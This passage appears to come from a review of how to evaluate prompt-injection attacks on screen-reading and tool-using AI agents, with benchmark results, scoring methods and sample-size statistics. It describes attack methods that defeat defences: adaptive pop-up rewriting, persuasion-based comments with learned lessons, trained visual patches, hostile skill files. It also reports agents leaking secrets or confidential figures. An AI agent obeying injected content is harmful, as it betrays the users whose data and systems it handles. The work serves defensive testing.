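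Equal budgets still put the joint attack at a disadvantage, because it has more parts to vary and ten attempts cover a smaller share of the possibilities. If a plot of success after each attempt shows the joint attack still improving when the others have levelled off, all three conditions need more attempts. Starting the joint search from the best single-channel attacks is also sensible, but the attempts used to find them count towards its budget.

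Testing each channel with equal effort shows the developer which one is weaker, which the developer needs to know before choosing what to protect. It doesn't predict what real attackers will do, because they concentrate on the channel that looks weakest or the one for which they already have tools. To estimate the danger, the tester can then give an attacker the same total budget and let it choose where to strike, as ANGLER does, limited to the channels that attacker can reach.

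Dividing test effort among channels in proportion to past attacks would be a mistake, because those proportions partly reflect past defences. If most attackers have used text and the developer starts filtering it, attackers have a new reason to try pictures. Testers who spend little effort on pictures would miss this shift.

### AdaptiveVPI

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues, who built the shopping pop-up with the hidden link address, published the most direct test of adaptive attacks on screen-reading agents. Their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, has 360 attack pages. Each combination of ten websites, six pop-ups and three attacker goals has one version for agents that receive only screenshots and another for agents that also receive an indexed element list. All the pop-ups look harmless and hide the link's address in the HTML.

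The fixed attacker uses these pages unchanged. The adaptive attacker is Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that receives a description of the defence. It can rewrite the pop-up's title, body and button label, and choose between a few backgrounds, but it can't change the user's task, the link, or the text of the page behind it. For each page, it has up to ten runs against the defended agent, including one with the original pop-up. After each run it receives the defence's output or, for prompt-only defences, the agent's response. After the search, the researchers run the selected page three more times and report those results, so that a lucky success during the search doesn't inflate the rate.

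They record three stages:

- Diversion: the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- Engagement: the agent clicks, types or otherwise interacts there.
- Compromise: the agent requests the file, types something into the fake sign-in form, or grants the permission.

Interactions and compromises count only if they happen before the defence raises an alarm or blocks an action. Downloads need no landing page, so only the third stage applies to them. Compromise is a slightly generous measure because any text typed into the sign-in form counts, even if it isn't a password.

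The stages help testers distinguish attacks that a defence stopped from attacks that the agent failed to complete. Without a defence, the agent with an element list always reached the sign-in or permission page, but in 15.3% of runs it did nothing there. A tester who measured only compromise might credit a defence with stopping the attack in those runs. With the detector SnapGuard, the screenshot-only agent reached the page in 76.7% of runs but never interacted with it, so the detector intervened at the landing page. After the attacker adapted, the agent interacted with the page in 83.3% of runs.

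The table shows compromise rates, with 540 runs behind each figure for a single defence:

| Defence | Screenshot only, fixed | Screenshot only, adaptive | With element list, fixed | With element list, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | – | 89.3% | – |
| WARD-2B | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the task | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
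| Examples of cautious reasoning in the prompt | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Image classifier | 92.0% | 96.9% | 89.3% | 95.6% |
| Average of all defences tested | 78.2% | 91.87% | 81.4% | 91.99% |

The averages rose by only 14 and 11 points, because the fixed pages already defeated most of the defences. For the screenshot-only agent, the three defences that had seemed to work (SnapGuard, DeAction and the prompt examples) account for more than four-fifths of the rise.

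SnapGuard's early success was partly accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the image's overall complexity, which had little to do with the message. When the attacker could change the background as well as the wording, most of the protection disappeared.

Zhang and colleagues did not run the adaptive search against an undefended agent, so the table lacks a baseline for it. The image classifier can serve as one, because it raised no alarms on the fixed pages and so gave no protection there. Compromise rates with the classifier still rose by 5 to 6 points under the adaptive search, which suggests that the search made the pop-ups more persuasive as well as harder to detect. Under the same search, compromise rates were 15 to 19 points lower with SnapGuard than with the classifier, and about 22 points lower with DeAction for the agent with an element list. But DeAction raised false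 alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with that agent.

WARD-2B, which had caught every attack in its developers' comparison, made almost no difference here even before the attacker adapted. The same researchers found that it stopped every compromise from VPI-Bench's pop-ups, which state the malicious request openly. Retraining it on AdaptiveVPI's pages cut compromise to zero for both agents, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% with screenshots only and to 76.7% with the element list. The zero was also measured against the fixed attack, on the kind of page the guard had been trained on. Nobody has reported a new attack search against the retrained guard.

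The pop-up's wording appeared only in the screenshot, even for the agent that had an element list, so the attacker could reword the message but not move it to another channel. The near-identical averages of 91.87% and 91.99% therefore don't show that the number of channels is unimportant. The experiment did not test an adaptive search over text, pictures and both together.

Successful pages also worked on two other models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, with average compromise rates of 84% to 95%. An attacker could therefore search for attack pages using one agent and use them on another. However, the researchers transferred only pages that had compromised Qwen in at least two of three runs, and these pages compromised Gemma about as often with no defence as with one. The transfer may be due more to weak agents than to evaded defences, and none of the three models is near the frontier.

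### Old techniques on newer models

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports a far more reassuring result. Saban rewrote attack techniques by hand from the descriptions in earlier red-teaming papers, often because the original messages were never released. The resulting benchmark, CUA-HandCrafted, has 793 runs with agents that read both a screenshot and an accessibility tree. Most were single-step tests on two older models, where about 6.5% of attacks succeeded. All the successful attacks convinced the agent to stop work. On multi-step tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the attacks succeeded in 0 of 140 runs. Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when it was instructed to follow any notices on the page.

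Zero successes in 140 attempts does not rule out a real weakness. Saban gives 2.6% as the upper end of the 95% interval for the success rate. If the true rate were 2%, 140 independent attempts would all fail about 6% of the time, but an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

The evidence is also weaker than one would expect from 140 runs. The agents completed the user's task in only 28 of the 40 runs that copied the published techniques most closely. In the other 12, the attacks may have failed only because the agents lacked skill. No attack succeeded in the 28 runs, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 12%.

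Saban then added a small automated search that altered text appended to each message, making five attempts for each of ten combinations of task and message. It failed in all 50 runs on each model. But its only feedback was whether the attack had worked, and since none did, it had no better version to build on and amounted to a handful of random guesses. Saban accepts that a stronger search might succeed.

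The same two models were much easier to attack when they worked as coding agents and loaded hostile skill files, which are documents that tell an agent how to do a job. On Sonnet 4.6, one handwritten attack succeeded in all 40 runs, while two others failed in all 80. A tester who had tried only those two would have reported a success rate of zero here as well. The best attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 79 of 100 runs. Saban concludes that developers have hardened their models mainly for browsing. That may be right, but hostile skill files are also harder to refuse than a stranger's text on a webpage, because agents are supposed to follow skill files.

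Even within the browser, the placement of the message mattered. In Saban's rerun of part of VPI-Bench, the two newer models attempted the attacker's goal in 1 of 30 runs with pop-ups and 5 of 20 runs with hostile text in the page's content. Most of those attempts could not be completed in the test environment, but they are in tension with the headline result of zero.

### An attacker that learns from refusals

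Saban attributes the high rates in earlier papers to machine-optimised messages that don't resemble natural language. *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this, because its attacker writes readable prose and still defeats newer models. The experiment used 50 cases from the sandbox of Liao and colleagues, in which the attacker controls one forum comment. Grok-4.3 wrote each comment using eleven general principles of persuasion. When an attack failed, a second call to Grok diagnosed the failure from the run and added a general lesson to a library that all later attempts could use.

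Each case allowed up to ten attempts. An attempt succeeded only if the agent achieved the attacker's goal and also finished the user's task, which is a stricter standard than most tests use. A program inspected the machine to check both conditions.

| Agent | Fixed message | New messages, no feedback | New messages, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
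| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% |

The rise from 0% to 28% for Gemini reflects several changes. The fixed message seems to have had only one attempt per case, and because an agent's behaviour varies, ten repeats might have produced a success. The rise from 8% to 28% is better evidence for the value of feedback, because both conditions had the same limit of ten attempts. The number of successful cases rose from 4 (95% interval 3.2% to 18.8%) to 14 (17.5% to 41.7%).

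On the project's web page, Xiong and colleagues break the rise down by feedback round, from 8% to 14%, 20% and 28%. These figures are cumulative. Once an attack succeeds on a case, that case stays in the count, so the total can never go down. Extra attempts would raise it even if the attacker learned nothing.

A budget counted per case can also hide the effort that went into building the library. Xiong and colleagues froze the library and gave the attacker one attempt at each of 50 new cases, built around a task it had not seen. The success rate on Gemini was 26% with the library and 6% without it. A per-case count records one query for each of these attacks and omits the attacker's earlier work on other cases. A report should state whether lessons carry over between cases, and a channel comparison should start every condition with an equally good library. AdaptiveVPI avoids the problem by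 starting afresh for each page and defence.

SIR's attacker also sees more than a real commenter would, including the agent's screens, its actions and any reasoning the model returns. A commenter can't watch a stranger's agent, but can pay for access to the same model and practise on it. Practising on a different model helps too. Adding one lesson learned from Opus 4.6 raised success on Gemini from 8% to 18%, and adding another instead raised it from 8% to 12%, though these gains represent only five and two more successful cases.

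All the attacks in SIR used the same forum comment, so it doesn't compare channels, but its costs can be used to estimate the price of an equal-effort comparison. One round of 50 cases cost about $250 in agent runs on Opus 4.8 and $25 on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Ten rounds each for text, pictures and both together would therefore cost up to about $7,500 on Opus 4.8 and $750 on Gemini, and twice that to test the agent with and without a fix. The actual cost would be somewhat lower because cases drop out once an attack succeeds.

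### Hundreds of queries and stronger attackers

An attacker who can automate the work can make far more than ten attempts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) allowed up to 320 queries per scenario. Sixteen attacking agents worked in eight teams of two, shared notes and could look up the best messages found so far. The targets were models that read text from tools, not agents that operate a screen.

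In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make the model call a tool that had nothing to do with the user's request. The calls were harmless in themselves. The researchers chose them so that a refusal would reflect distrust of the instruction and not recognition of an obvious danger. They also switched off the defences that Google runs outside its models. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the success rates were:

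| Target | Within 150 queries | Within 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most resistant model, but the attack success rate against it more than doubled when the query budget doubled. The attacker's strength mattered at least as much as the budget. Three weaker Gemini models, given the same 150 queries, never succeeded against it, so a developer who tested only with them would have found no weakness.

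Attackers also succeeded more often when they had more feedback or could remember what had worked. A weaker attacker's success rate within 150 queries rose from 0% to 8% when it could read Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning. In a test on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker succeeded in 65% of scenarios when it began with no stored strategies, and in 95% when it could save what had worked and reuse it in later scenarios.

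A tester who compares channels can mistake a weak attacker for a safe channel. A model that writes persuasive text may be poor at designing pictures, which would make the picture channel look safer than it is. Using the same model in every condition doesn't remove this bias. The tester can check for it by repeating part of the search with a second attacker, or with a person who is good at visual design.

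These rates are not estimates for finished products. Kurakin and colleagues also attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with its external defences on, using a different attacking model, GLM-5.3, and 25 queries per scenario. They succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios from an established benchmark. The external defences may explain much of the difference from 97%, but the attacking model, the query limit and the scenarios also changed.

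### What developers publish

Developers' own figures depend just as heavily on the budget. These are results for Claude models:

| Test | Attempts allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, Opus 4.5 | 100 per environment | 8.0% of attacks, or 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Graphical interface, Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| General test by the security firm Gray Swan, Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |

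The first row comes from Anthropic, the second from VentureBeat, and the third from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The tasks and the counting differ between rows, so the rows can't be read as a trend. In the first row, the attacker has 100 attempts, but the rate is the share of individual attacks that worked, not the share of environments where at least one worked. These two measures can differ widely. For Sonnet 4.5 without extra safeguards, Anthropic reports that 13.8% of attacks worked, while the system card for its successor, as Saban cites it, puts the rate at 49.36% of scenarios. Both figures are for an attacker with many attempts in a browser, though the test sets may differ.

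Newer models have clearly improved. Anthropic writes that Opus 5's largest gains in agentic safety over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browser use. In Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, describes a further improvement for Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but even if the scenarios are independent, that result is consistent with a true rate as high as 2% to 3%.

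Google's results show a much lower success rate for reused attacks than for attacks that could adapt. Kurakin and colleagues cite Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which found that injections people wrote for Gray Swan's public competition succeed less than 1% of the time when reused on recent Gemini models. Their own swarm, which could revise its messages, reached 34% on Gemini 4 Argon without external defences. The tasks differ, so the gap doesn't measure adaptation alone, but it fits the argument in Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. OpenAI, writing about its own browser agent, said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved".

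Anthropic reports its adaptive tests by surface (coding, computer use and browser use), so a single browser figure combines attacks through every observation channel the agent reads. None of the developers' rates quoted here is broken down by channel. A low browser rate is a good reason to choose a model, but the shopping agent's developer can't use it to work out whether an attacker with 100 attempts would do better through the tree, the picture or both.

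## Scoring attacks and judging whether differences are real

Suppose the tester has attacked the shopping agent through text, through pictures, and through both together, with equal effort each time. To compare the results, the tester has to decide what counts as a successful attack in a run and how big a difference must be before chance is unlikely to explain it.

### What to record in each run

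Each run needs five records. The examples assume a pop-up that leads to a fake sign-in form.

| Record | In the shopping example | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The pop-up's wording entered the model's input through the tree, the screenshot or both | Log of the model's input |
| Adoption | The agent's written reasoning treats signing in as part of its job | Reasoning log |
| Attempt | The agent clicks "Continue" and looks for the password | Action log |
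| Completed harm | The attacker's server receives the password | Server's request log |
| User's task | The agent names the cheapest 55-inch television | Known correct answer |

Recording whether the agent was exposed to the attack in each run lets the tester calculate two success rates. If the agent opens a hostile manual in 40 of 100 runs and the attack succeeds in 20 of those, the success rate is 20% across all runs and 50% across exposed runs. The second rate helps explain the result, but comparisons between channels should use the first, because the runs in which an agent chooses to open the manual may also differ from the others in other ways.

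Evaluations need to record completed harm separately from completion of the user's task, because both can happen in one run. As *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) notes about the AgentDojo benchmark, an agent can make the malicious tool call and then go back and finish what the user wanted. A test that stops at the first outcome, as MobileInject does, hides this. Only 1 of the 972 runs that Wang and colleagues made with the MobAgent program ended with both the harm and the user's task completed.

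The reported attack success rate can change depending on which stage of an attack counts as success. WASP, the benchmark with hostile posts on copies of Reddit and GitLab, has an intermediate rate for agents that get diverted at any point and an end-to-end rate for those that complete the attacker's task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts every diversion as a successful attack. This is a reasonable choice that errs on the side of caution, but the resulting rate isn't comparable to an end-to-end rate.

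A single attack can also cause more than one harm. In VPI-Bench, 54.9% of the 306 test cases combine a privacy leak with an unauthorised change, such as uploading a private file and then deleting it. Cao and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out every step, so if the agent uploads the file but doesn't delete it, the attack counts as a failure even though the data has leaked. Scoring each harm separately would record the leak.

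Finally, the rates for different stages need a common denominator. For the screenshot-only agent with SnapGuard, Zhang and colleagues report an interaction rate of zero but a compromise rate of 24.3%, because only the compromise rate includes downloads. All the compromises were downloads, which works out to about 131 of 180 download runs, or 73%.

### Where attacks drop out

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how many attacks survive each step between the model's answer and a change on the computer. Their attack is a visual patch, a rectangle of ordinary-looking web content whose pixels they trained to make a model produce a chosen command. The patch contains no written instruction. Training it requires access to the model under attack, which few real attackers of commercial agents have.

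The researchers combined 15 attacker goals, two webpages and four harmless user tasks into 120 test cases, and ran each case once on each of five models. They checked whether the model's output contained the command, whether the agent's software recognised it as an action, and whether the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted, for example with a private key copied or a service stopped.

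| Model | Command in output | Recognised as an action | State changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS looks like the most vulnerable model in the first column and the safest in the last. It reliably produced the command, but then clicked in the wrong places or repeated actions. A better controller around the same model might turn many of those failures into successful attacks.

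The first drop is harder to interpret than the second. Liu and colleagues list the output rate among their live results but elsewhere describe it as an offline measure, taken on saved screenshots. If it was offline, part of the fall from 84.5% to 47.0% comes from how a live browser crops, compresses and draws the patch, and only the rest comes from the agent's software. A tester who wants to know where attacks fail should take every measurement from the same run.

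The control tests show that both the content and the position of the patch mattered. The model produced the command in 11 of 12 tests with the patch in its trained position, but in none of 96 tests across eight nearby positions. Harmless images of the same size never triggered the attack.

### When low attack success means incompetence

One of the lowest attack success rates in MobileInject, 14.81%, was for GLM-4.6V running in the M3A agent program. The table compares that agent with the same model in the other program and with Gemini-3-Flash, using 108 runs each:

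| Agent | Noticed the injection | Adopted the goal | Acted on it | Attack succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V, M3A | 7.4% | 77.8% | 26.9% | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.6V, MobAgent | 6.5% | 96.3% | 74.1% | 66.7% | 0.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, MobAgent | 65.7% | 35.2% | 39.8% | 24.1% | 54.6% |

Attack success alone is a misleading measure of safety. It ranks GLM-4.6V with M3A as safer than Gemini-3-Flash, although GLM-4.6V usually adopted the attacker's goal and then failed to carry it out, while Gemini-3-Flash detected most of the injections and finished more than half of the users' tasks. Changing the agent program had a modest effect on how often GLM-4.6V adopted the attacker's goal and a large effect on how often it achieved that goal.

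Wang and colleagues use an automated evaluator to label adoption, and their software requires at least one adoption label in any run where the attack succeeded and the agent's reasoning is available. That rule can account for at most 16 of the 84 runs labelled as adoption. The attack failed in the other 92 runs, and the evaluator still found adoption in 68 of them, so the finding doesn't depend on the rule.

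More seriously, the paper gives no completion rate for M3A on clean pages. With MobAgent, GLM-4.6V completed 44.4% of tasks when there was no attack. If its clean rate with M3A was similar, the attack was preventing it from finishing tasks it could otherwise do, but if that rate was near zero, the agent barely worked even without an attack.

Combining the stages into one score can reward this kind of failure. The MobileInject safety score gives 40 of its 100 points for attacks that fail and 20 each for noticing the injection, not adopting its goal and not acting on it. It does not count whether the agent completes the user's task. GLM-4.6V scored 54.6 with M3A, second among nine models. GPT-5.4-Nano scored lower, at 47.4, and completed a quarter of its users' tasks.

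Cao and colleagues found an even wider gap with an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS. The model attempted the attacker's task in 79% of cases on the imitation Amazon site and 70% on the messaging site, but never completed it. In one run it wrote that it would check its notes for the user's bank account number, then went on opening messages without looking for any notes. The attempt rates in RedTeamCUA show the same problem to a lesser degree.

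Testers can separate resistance from lack of skill by varying how much work the attack requires. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) uses goals that the agent can reach on the current page, after one navigation, or after several, as well as a goal that needs only a click on a highlighted link. An agent that falls for the easy versions but not the long ones is probably unable to complete the long ones. A tester can also have the user ask for the attacker's goal directly, in a harmless sandbox version. If the agent fails even then, an attack success rate of zero is weak evidence of good judgement.

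### State checks and model judges

Testers can score harm by inspecting the computer, the application's records or a server's log, or they can ask a language model to judge a record of the run. VPI-Bench uses three language models, which read the agent's log along with descriptions of the user's task and the attacker's task. They decide by majority vote whether the agent attempted the attack and whether it completed it. On 100 logs that the researchers labelled by hand, the vote matched their labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completion.

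That is good accuracy, although with 100 logs the true figure for completion could be between about 89% and 98%. The three judges were versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were also among the agents under test. We can't tell from overall accuracy whether the mistakes were missed attacks or false alarms, or whether some kinds of attack led to more of them.

For a channel comparison, the last point matters most. If a judge misses a share m of successful attacks and wrongly reports a share f of unsuccessful ones, then:

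measured difference = true difference × (1 − m − f)

With both errors at 5%, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 9, which is tolerable. But the formula assumes that the errors are equal in both conditions. Suppose text attacks and picture attacks both succeed in 60% of runs, and a judge that reads only written logs misses 5% of the text successes and 15% of the picture successes. The measured rates will be 57% and 51%, a gap created entirely by the judge. A tester who uses a judge should therefore check a hand-labelled sample from every channel condition. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) studies the related problem of errors that vary with the version of the agent, comparing judges with recorded software tests for 35 coding agents.

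State checks generally match human scores more often than model judges do. In *OpenComputer* (2026), which covers ordinary tasks rather than attacks, people scored 120 completed computer tasks. A program that read the application's state agreed with them on 113, and a model judge that read the action log and selected screenshots agreed on 95. The judge often saw only part of a terminal window and had to infer the rest. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), giving judges tools to inspect the environment improved F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, by an average of 0.13.

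#### GreyZone

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses state checks to score attacks. It tests automated red-teaming tools in 46 scenarios built around ten existing open-source applications. In each scenario, a program checks the application's records for one specified violation. The program doesn't use the red-teaming tool's own verdict, which the researchers store separately so they can examine disagreements between the two. Most of the agents in these scenarios work through software tools rather than a screen, but the scoring method also applies to agents that use a screen.

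The program must also record the starting state, or it may attribute earlier events to the agent. In the banking scenarios, it saves a list of existing transactions after the attacker has planted the hostile content, so only the agent's later actions count.

Zhou and colleagues report two case studies, each a single run. In the first, a red-teaming tool sent ten messages to a coding agent to extract a secret key. The agent refused to post the key but posted part of its hash, a fingerprint computed from it. A search of all ten replies found no secret values, so the attack failed. The case also shows a limit of exact matching, which can miss a secret that an agent releases in fragments or in encoded form.

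In the second, an office assistant refused the first request for figures from a confidential memo. After the fifth message, it got the figures from another agent and posted them to a group. The program found them in the agents' messages to each other and in the group reply. A scorer who stopped at the first refusal would have recorded the attack as a failure.

GreyZone counts crashes, timeouts and failed deliveries separately from completed runs in which the program found no violation. If hostile pictures make pages fail to load more often than hostile text does, counting those failures as resistance will make the picture channel look safer.

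State checks can't measure adoption, because it leaves no trace outside the agent's reasoning. A sensible approach is to use state checks to measure whether the harm and the user's task were completed, action logs to measure attempts, and a model judge with hand-checked samples to measure adoption.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the best single-channel attack succeeds in 75% of runs and the joint attack in 85%. The number of independent runs needed in each condition is approximately:

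n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of declaring a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 247, or about 250 runs per condition. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size. In the four-condition test (clean, text, picture, both), the main effect of hostile text compares half of all the runs with the other half. The interaction subtracts one difference from another, and each difference uses only half of the runs, so its variance is four times as large. If 500 runs in total can detect a 10-point main effect, a 10-point interaction needs about 2,000, or 500 in each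 condition. The number is somewhat lower if the clean page's success rate is near zero, because that condition then adds almost no noise. The equal-exposure control in MobileInject had around 48 runs per condition.

Pairing, which means running both attacks on the same cases, can reduce these numbers. Only the cases where the outcomes differ then help show which attack is stronger. Suppose that, in every 100 cases, the joint attack alone succeeds in 12 and the single-channel attack alone succeeds in 2. The difference is still 10 points, but about 110 cases are enough to detect it. If the two attacks' outcomes on each case are unrelated, pairing doesn't help, and the comparison again needs about 250 cases.

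Pairing is worthwhile because attack rates can differ greatly between tasks. In VPI-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the email attacks in 96.67% of runs when the user had asked it to reply to messages, and in 16.67% when the user had asked for a summary. If one channel condition contained more reply tasks than another, the gap between them could be much larger than any effect of the channel.

### Runs that are not independent

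The figure of 250 assumes independent runs. If a test instead runs each task m times and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task, then for a single condition's success rate:

effective number of runs = total runs ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 25 tasks, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 250 runs contain about as much information as 45 independent ones. Even unlimited repeats could not raise that above 50. The precision of a paired comparison depends on how much the difference between the attacks varies from task to task, because the difficulty that both conditions share cancels out.

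A spread calculated over repeats alone can understate uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of test cases. In VPI-Bench, messaging attacks on Claude Sonnet 3.7 controlling a whole computer succeeded in 46.2% of runs, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points across three repeats of the same 13 cases. If each case nearly always gave the same result when repeated, the standard error for messaging attacks in general would be about 14 points.

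Tasks can also share websites, attacker goals or wording. Most of the figures in AdaptiveVPI come from 540 runs, but those runs cover only ten websites with one user task each, and the 600 runs in AgentHijack reuse 15 goals. The tester should group the analysis by whatever the runs share, for example by resampling whole tasks or goals instead of individual runs when calculating an interval.

Another approach is a statistical model with a separate term for each source of variation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) uses generalized linear mixed models for AI benchmarks. These can estimate how difficult each item is and how much of the variation comes from each source. For a channel test, the model would include the channel condition, the user's task and the attacker's goal.

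Such models usually use log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and this changes what counts as an interaction. Suppose the attacker's goal happens in 2% of clean runs and each single-channel attack succeeds in 20%. Adding the effects in percentage points predicts a joint rate of 38%, while adding them in log-odds predicts 75%. A measured joint rate of 60% is therefore a positive interaction in percentage points but a negative one in log-odds. The tester should choose the scale before seeing the results.

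### MobileInject's defence comparison

In MobileInject's defence tests, Wang and colleagues added five protective prompts, one at a time, to GLM-4.5V running in MobAgent. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 90 of 108 runs. With SCoT, a prompt that makes the agent reason through safety questions before acting, they succeeded in 76, a drop of 13.0 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues allowed for shared workflows and goals and got a 95% interval of −3.7 to 33.3 points, so the defence may have prevented a third of the attacks or made them slightly more successful. A standard test that treats all 216 runs as independent gives a narrower interval of roughly 2 to 24 points and a p-value of about 0.02, which many papers would report as a significant improvement. Judging by the difference in width, the 108 instances gave about as much information as 39 independent ones.

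The paper also corrects for testing several differences at once. If five useless defences each have an independent 5% chance of appearing to work, at least one will appear to work 23% of the time. The paper uses Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and never lets an adjusted p-value fall below the one before it. The adjusted p-value for SCoT was 0.486. If the correction covered the five defences and SCoT had the smallest p-value, its unadjusted p-value would have been about 0.10, which also misses the usual 0.05 threshold.

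The drop is also slightly overstated, because it is calculated from 90, the highest of the three totals from the repeated undefended test. Calculated from their average, the drop is 11.4 points.

The test was too small to show whether SCoT is useful, but the task results suggest a practical problem. The agent completed only 1 of 108 user tasks with or without SCoT, so most runs in which SCoT prevented an attack achieved nothing. Safety Sandwich, which surrounds outside content with safety reminders, prevented 11 attacks, compared with SCoT's 14, but raised the number of completed tasks to 10. A user might prefer it, though a fair choice between the two would take far more runs.

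A channel evaluation can easily involve more comparisons than this. The tester should name one or two main comparisons in advance, such as the joint attack against its equal-exposure control, and correct the others for multiple comparisons. Picking the strongest of several attacks after seeing the results causes a similar error. If four attacks each have a true success rate of 50% and the tester runs each one 50 times, the best will score about 57% on average. Estimating the success rate from fresh runs of the chosen attack, as in AdaptiveVPI, removes that bias.

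### The minimum results table

A joint evaluation should publish counts as well as percentages, because readers can use counts to catch mistakes. VPI-Bench, for example, lists GPT-5's attack success on the imitation Amazon site as 96.5%, with no variation across three repeats. Each repeat has 19 cases, so its success rate can be 94.7% or 100% but nothing in between, and either the average or the spread must be wrong.

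The figures in the table below are invented. They describe the shopping agent without its text filter, with 100 cases run three times in each condition. Every count is out of 300 runs, including those with technical failures. To measure a fix, a tester would repeat the six rows with the fix active and add a column for its alarms.

| Hostile content | Reached agent as text | Reached agent as picture | Goal adopted | Attempted | Harm completed | User's task completed | Technical failures |
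|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 246 | 6 |
| Text once | 294 | 0 | 216 | 201 | 180 | 132 | 6 |
| Text twice | 294 | 0 | 222 | 207 | 186 | 126 | 6 |
| Picture once | 0 | 288 | 120 | 99 | 75 | 189 | 9 |
| Picture twice | 0 | 288 | 126 | 108 | 81 | 183 | 9 |
| Both once | 291 | 285 | 252 | 240 | 225 | 96 | 9 |

The comparisons underneath should set the joint attack against the strongest single-channel attack, the stronger of the two doubled attacks, and a named prediction such as independence. In this example, the joint attack leads the doubled text attack by 39 runs, or 13 points. Each comparison needs an interval that allows for shared cases, a p-value corrected for the number of tests, and the number of cases in which each side did better.

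Totals can't show which attacks succeeded on which cases, so the tester should also release a file with one row per run, giving the case, the channel condition, the repeat number and the five records.
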